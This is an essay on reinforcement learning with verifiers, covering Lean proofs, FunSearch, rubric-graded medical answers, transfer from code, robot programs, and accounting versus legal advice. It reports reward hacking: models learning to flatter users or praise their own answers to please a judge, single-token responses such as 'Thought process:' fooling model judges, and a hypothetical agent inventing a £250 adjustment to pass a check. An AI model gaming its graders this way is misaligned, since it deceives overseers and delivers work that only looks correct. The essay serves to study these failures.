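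People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the definition of a prime had `0 < k` instead of `1 < k`, no number would count as prime, because 1 divides everything. Lean would then accept a proof that every prime is smaller than 10.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. According to the Xena blog, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. In other cases, the code doesn't state the intended result. OpenAI released several hundred mathematical papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state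 the paper's main result. Lean's kernel could accept all of that code, so a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would be misled.

The kernel also can't show whether a theorem was worth proving or why it holds. It checks a proof that 7 is prime in the same way as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of several AI models. Its second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this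 a joke and that the true figure was 60,000.

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, published on Tao's blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The objection resembles the complaints about test suites. Famous problems used to be good tests of insight because solving one required new ideas, which others would then study and simplify. A system that produces a correct proof nobody can follow passes the test but provides little of the understanding mathematicians wanted from a solution.

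Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the meaning of mathematical understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could fully absorb, and Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. There is some support for this. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts had managed to unpack an AI proof of a weaker result. Critics also called the 17 million lines incomprehensible only a few days after they became public.

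A computer-checked proof is more valuable when the result was in doubt. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) compare two cases in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians already believed the theorem, so Avigad and colleagues expect the code to have little lasting value. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came with a mostly incomprehensible written proof. The Lean version mattered a great deal in that case because it removed nearly all doubt that the answer was right.

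When papers become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to readers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted 47,127 listings of mathematics preprints from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than a year earlier. Listings in a weighted mix of other fields also grew, but mathematics was 11.9% above the level predicted from that mix. The paper attributes the increase to AI only indirectly, based on its timing and on other evidence about who uses AI. It concludes that checking, selection and attention have become the main constraints on research. A kernel makes checking easier only for papers that come with formal proofs.

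Few other fields could copy this approach soon. Mathematicians had agreed on axioms and definitions for generations before anyone wrote Mathlib, so its contributors were translating an existing standard. A lawyer who wanted to formalise "reasonable care" would first have to settle what it means, and courts have deliberately left that open.

### Searching against a scoring program

A short program can measure how good any attempted solution to some problems is, so these problems need no proof. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to search for better solutions to such problems.

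One of their problems resembles the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Players look for three cards that, on each feature, are either all the same or all different. At most 20 cards can be laid out without including such a trio. Mathematicians call a collection without a trio a cap set, and ask how large one can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and the largest known cap set had 496.

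FunSearch worked on this problem as follows:

1. A person wrote a scoring program. It takes the cards in order of priority, keeps each card that doesn't complete a trio with two it has already kept, and returns the number of cards kept.
2. The person also wrote a crude function that gives every card a priority.
3. The system showed a language model some of the best priority functions found so far and asked for a better one.
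4. The system ran the new function and scored the result. It discarded functions that crashed or took too long.
5. It stored the rest with their scores and returned to step 3.

This eventually produced a cap set of 512 cards. The language model's parameters never changed, but the collection of functions from which the system drew its examples improved. The result was a short program, not just a list of cards, so mathematicians could read it for clues about the structure of the solution, which they could not easily get from the Riemann proof.

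AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch that worked on the hexagon puzzle in Jason Wei's essay, can edit whole files instead of a single function. It uses stronger models, so it needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method published in 1969. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

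The approach needs a continuous reward, the last property on Jason Wei's list. A function that yields 480 cards is better than one that yields 450, so the system can build on it even though neither sets a record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because they saw no good way to score a partial proof. Success with Lean shows that a yes-or-no check can be enough for a model that already succeeds occasionally, or that can split a proof into smaller statements and check each one.

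A high score must also be hard to get without solving the problem. The cap-set program examines every possible trio, so a high score can't be a mistake. Google's job-scheduling rule had a weaker check, because its score came from a simulation based on past workloads. A rule could do well in the simulation and badly on future jobs, so Google also had to measure the benefit in use.

In both systems, people wrote the scoring program before the search began. Zhang and colleagues note that this is true of self-improving systems generally, and that a loop with a flawed verifier ends up optimising the flaw. They measured how well the verifiers that agents wrote with *Veritas* agreed with official ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

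| Tasks | Agreement with the official verifier |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.79 |
| Bug reports from Python projects | 0.72 |
| Scientific work at the command line | 0.55 |
| General work at the command line | 0.47 |

All of these beat the verifiers that seven ordinary coding agents wrote with the same model. But agreement of about a half would be an unreliable basis for thousands of rounds of search. Each of these tasks also ends in something a program can inspect, such as a changed database or a file, but there is no comparable record when the product is advice.

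### Rubrics and model judges

For answers that no program can score, developers can have a language model grade them against a rubric. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An invented rubric could give points for good features of the answer and take them away for dangerous ones:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
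|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about another painkiller | 3 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the person to stop taking warfarin | −8 | No | Yes |
| Points earned | | 7 | 2 |

The reward is the points earned divided by the 10 available, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.2. Training can then proceed as it does with tests. The rubric gives partial credit, unlike a single pass or fail.

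If the judge overlooks the advice to stop taking warfarin, B's reward rises to 1.0 and training pushes the model towards the more dangerous answer. The people who write the rubric also have to foresee the danger, because an answer loses no points for a harmful suggestion that the rubric doesn't list.

OpenAI applied this principle to medicine in 2025 with *HealthBench*, a large benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small open model using rubrics written by stronger models. Their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall mark given without a rubric. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score instead of adding up points for each criterion, which suggests that the rubric helped mainly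 by directing the judge's attention.

The benchmark used for that comparison also relies on rubrics and a model judge. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write what these judges score highly, such as long answers that mention every likely criterion. Patients' outcomes would be a better test, but they would take months to collect and depend on many things besides the answer.

Giannone and colleagues used rubrics in medicine without any training. Their system blends two sets of predictions for the next token, one from the ordinary model and one from a model that can see the rubric. This raised scores on the hardest HealthBench conversations by up to 26.5%. The model could therefore write better answers when someone spelled out what a good answer contains, but real patients' questions don't come with a rubric.

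Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to writing in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, training a model with 30 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples. Its scores on open-ended tasks, especially in the humanities, rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Early in the work, the model learned to open answers by flattering the user or to praise its own response, because the judge gave such answers higher marks. The team added criteria against both behaviors. The problem resembles the Qwen Team's growing list of shortcuts in coding, but flattery is harder to identify because it differs from good manners only by degree, whereas a coding agent's shortcut usually leaves a trace in files or commands.

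Model judges can fail even when they have the right answer to compare with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and an empty response, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". The judges often accepted the response, a mistake that a program comparing two numbers can't make. The researchers had noticed the problem when a training run collapsed because the model had learned to write only such openings.

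Professional work combines several of these difficulties. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each, then examined individual claims in the resulting documents, such as a revenue figure. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, graders following an expert rubric still judged it wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. Choosing the most common answer is therefore a poor check here, though it works well enough on many mathematics problems.

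In one example, a task asks for a company's revenue for the year. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final one. All three give the currency as dollars, although the company reports in euros. Voting picks the draft figure and leaves the currency wrong, while checking the values against the files corrects both errors.

*VeriHarness* automates that comparison. One copy of the model looks for evidence to settle disagreements among the attempts, another tries to refute the claims that all the attempts share, and a third uses their findings to revise the best document. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the average score across five benchmarks by 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A verifier that had the same files and tools but chose among the attempts without this procedure gained about half as much. The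 model could evidently find many of its own mistakes once it could compare its answer with something outside it. The method can check a revenue figure against the files, but not a recommendation to buy the company, because no file contains one.

Research proposals are closer to the second kind of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. The human figure implies that a verifier trained on these labels would have to learn from experts who often disagree.

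With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 70%, so the best model may have had little or no skill at the task. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which could easily be luck. None of the newer models clearly improved on the August result, which is more telling because coding agents had become much more capable in the meantime.

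A judge that is right 60% of the time may still be useful for training. If its mistakes were random, they would tend to cancel over many examples, and the model would slowly learn what the experts prefer. But if the judge consistently scored proposals higher for sounding ambitious, for example, more examples would only teach the model to sound ambitious. TASTE measures how often judges disagree with experts, and a developer would also need to know whether the mistakes have a pattern that a model could exploit.

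### Carry-over from code and mathematics

Other fields wouldn't need their own verifiers if skill at checkable tasks carried over to everything else. The Riemann proof revived the question of whether it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams considers it possible that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields like mathematics and code, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky's prediction covers only tasks with a definite test, and wedding planning has none.

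Early studies looked at the effects of including code in pre-training. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of code and prose. Their best mixture gave relative improvements of 8.2% in ordinary-language reasoning and 4.2% in factual knowledge over a model trained only on prose. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that more code helped with arithmetic and with turning sentences into structured output, but could harm performance on grammar, word forms and knowledge of the world.

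The results may differ partly because of what the code replaced. When the amount of training text is fixed, adding code means removing prose, and some facts are lost with it. The 2024 study on task performance therefore also tested adding code without removing any prose. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards, and leading developers now routinely include a lot of code, so the studies are mainly useful for understanding causes.

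Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which properties of code help language models reason. In more than 3,000 experiments for *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, they fine-tuned models on different versions of the same programming material, some with the code's structure disturbed and others with its meaning disturbed. Disturbing the structure hurt performance more, particularly in mathematics and coding. But pseudocode, which imitates a program without following an exact grammar, could be as effective as real code. Even code with misleading comments remained useful if its surface patterns were intact. The benefit seems to come from orderly, step-by-step structure, which formal syntax is only one way to provide.

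Tests enter training through reinforcement learning, which again raises the question of whether gains in one field carry over to others. SWE-RL's gains outside coding were modest. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept its other abilities and improved at some of them, while the copy trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks outside mathematics.

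*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 92,000 problems from six fields. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training problems came from other fields. On logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they mostly improved only when trained on those problems directly. The researchers attribute this to pre-training, in which models see far more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three fields. If so, training on one subject can bring out abilities a model already has in another, but does little if pre-training didn't supply them. This fits the finding that a model could learn Fortran from tests only after it had seen some Fortran.

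All six fields have automatic checks, so the study can't show whether the skill transfers to tasks without them. The newest evidence is discouraging but limited. TASTE's rerun found no clear gain, and models in METR's tests were still worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Neither was a controlled experiment, which would train two copies of a current model for the same length of time, one on code and mathematics and one on something else, and then have experts grade both on work that has no automatic test.

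A more practical way to extend the method is for a model that programs well to turn part of another task into a program, as the coding agents did when they wrote Python to generate Brainfuck. For example, a model assisting an analyst can write code to recompute every total in a report, although the report has no test suite. This extends automatic checking to any part of a job that someone can express as a calculation, but the rest remains as hard to check as before.

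### Programs that control robots

Coding agents built for software now also write and debug programs that direct a robot's camera and gripper. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to put a moka pot on a stove. When the gripper closes on empty air, the agent examines images from before and after the attempt and finds that its program aimed at the centre of the pot. It changes the target to the handle and tries again from fifty starting positions.

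This feedback helps a great deal. ASPIRE, one of the systems in the survey, runs a robot program, records what each part did and stores successful routines for later use. On a set of simulated tasks, the recording and the stored routines together raised the success rate from 14% to 62%. An evolutionary search, broadly similar to AlphaEvolve's, added another 10 percentage points.

A simulator makes these repetitions possible. On a real robot, the task is barely resettable or efficient, in Karpathy's terms. Someone has to put the pot back after each attempt, and a dropped pot may break. If an attempt and the reset take two minutes, fifty attempts take an hour and forty minutes, while a test suite can run a small function on fifty inputs in well under a second.

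Simulation has its own drawbacks. Another system in the survey, Eurekaverse, writes training environments for robots and can test an environment only by training a robot's controller in it. A full run costs about $15 for the language model but occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours, so writing the programs is by far the cheaper part. A program that works in simulation may also fail on a real robot because the real pot is heavier or more slippery. Li and colleagues report that researchers rarely measure how often success in the simulator carries over to real robots.

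It can also be hard to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A software test checks a program's output directly, whereas a robot's judge may have to decide from camera images whether a pot is upright and on the burner. In one benchmark, the best of 13 model-based judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Suppose that judge is equally accurate on both, and 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed. It then accepts 77 of the successes and 207 of the 900 failures, so only 27% of the attempts it accepts are successes. An agent that saved every accepted routine would fill its library mostly with routines that don't work.

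The specification can be wrong in robotics too. In one analysis of failed attempts, about a quarter involved a condition for success that was missing from the instructions or a check that contradicted them. Still, people would seldom disagree about whether a pot is on the stove, so robotics has the agreement about results that legal advice lacks. Robot trials are slower and more expensive to repeat than software tests, and their results are harder to measure reliably. Better simulators and sensors could reduce these problems.

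### Reconciling accounts and advising on a lawsuit

Office tasks that are entirely digital can still differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions. To reconcile accounts, a bookkeeper explains every difference between a company's records and its bank statement. Suppose the records show £10,400 and the bank shows £10,650. The bookkeeper finds a £250 cheque that the company has sent but the recipient hasn't cashed. Since 10,650 − 250 = 10,400, the accounts agree.

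Bookkeeping already has something like a formal language. Every transaction appears in two places, and the totals must balance. A program can check this instantly, run on a thousand copies of the records and give partial credit based on how much remains unexplained. A company also has years of accounts that people have reconciled, which can serve as training examples with known answers.

If a verifier checked only the totals, an agent could easily cheat by inventing a £250 "adjustment" to make the accounts balance. A better verifier would require a document for every entry, which would rule out the invented adjustment but not a payment matched to the wrong invoice for the same amount. Weak software test suites have similar faults, and developers can fix them here in the same way, by adding a check whenever someone finds a new mistake.

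Suppose a client is suing for £80,000 and the other side offers £30,000 to settle. Going to trial would cost £15,000 whatever the result. If the chance of winning is 50%, a trial is worth 0.5 × 80,000 − 15,000 = £25,000 on average, and the client should take the offer. At 60% it is worth £33,000, and the client should refuse.

| Condition | Reconciling accounts | Advising on the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
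| Agreement about the right answer | High, once the documents are available | Competent lawyers may disagree |
| Speed | Seconds | Months or years |
| Scale | A machine can check many copies at once | The case goes to court once |
| Low noise | Good, if every entry needs a document | A strong case can lose and a weak one can win |
| Partial credit | The amount still unexplained | The verdict rarely shows which part of the advice was wrong |

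The advice depends on a difference of ten percentage points, and one verdict can't show which estimate was right. Even 100 similar trials would give a margin of error of about ten points either way. Most disputes also settle, so nobody learns how the trial would have gone, and the cases that go to trial aren't typical of the rest.

Parts of legal advice can be checked. A program can confirm that the cases a model cites exist, that its quotations are accurate and that it has the filing deadline right. A rubric can be used to check whether the advice mentions costs and the risk of an appeal. A model trained on those checks would probably make fewer embarrassing mistakes, but it could pass all of them and still misjudge the client's chances.

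The right advice also depends on the client. Someone who can't afford to lose £15,000 may sensibly take the settlement even if the chance of winning is 60%, so the lawyer has to ask about the client's finances before advising them.
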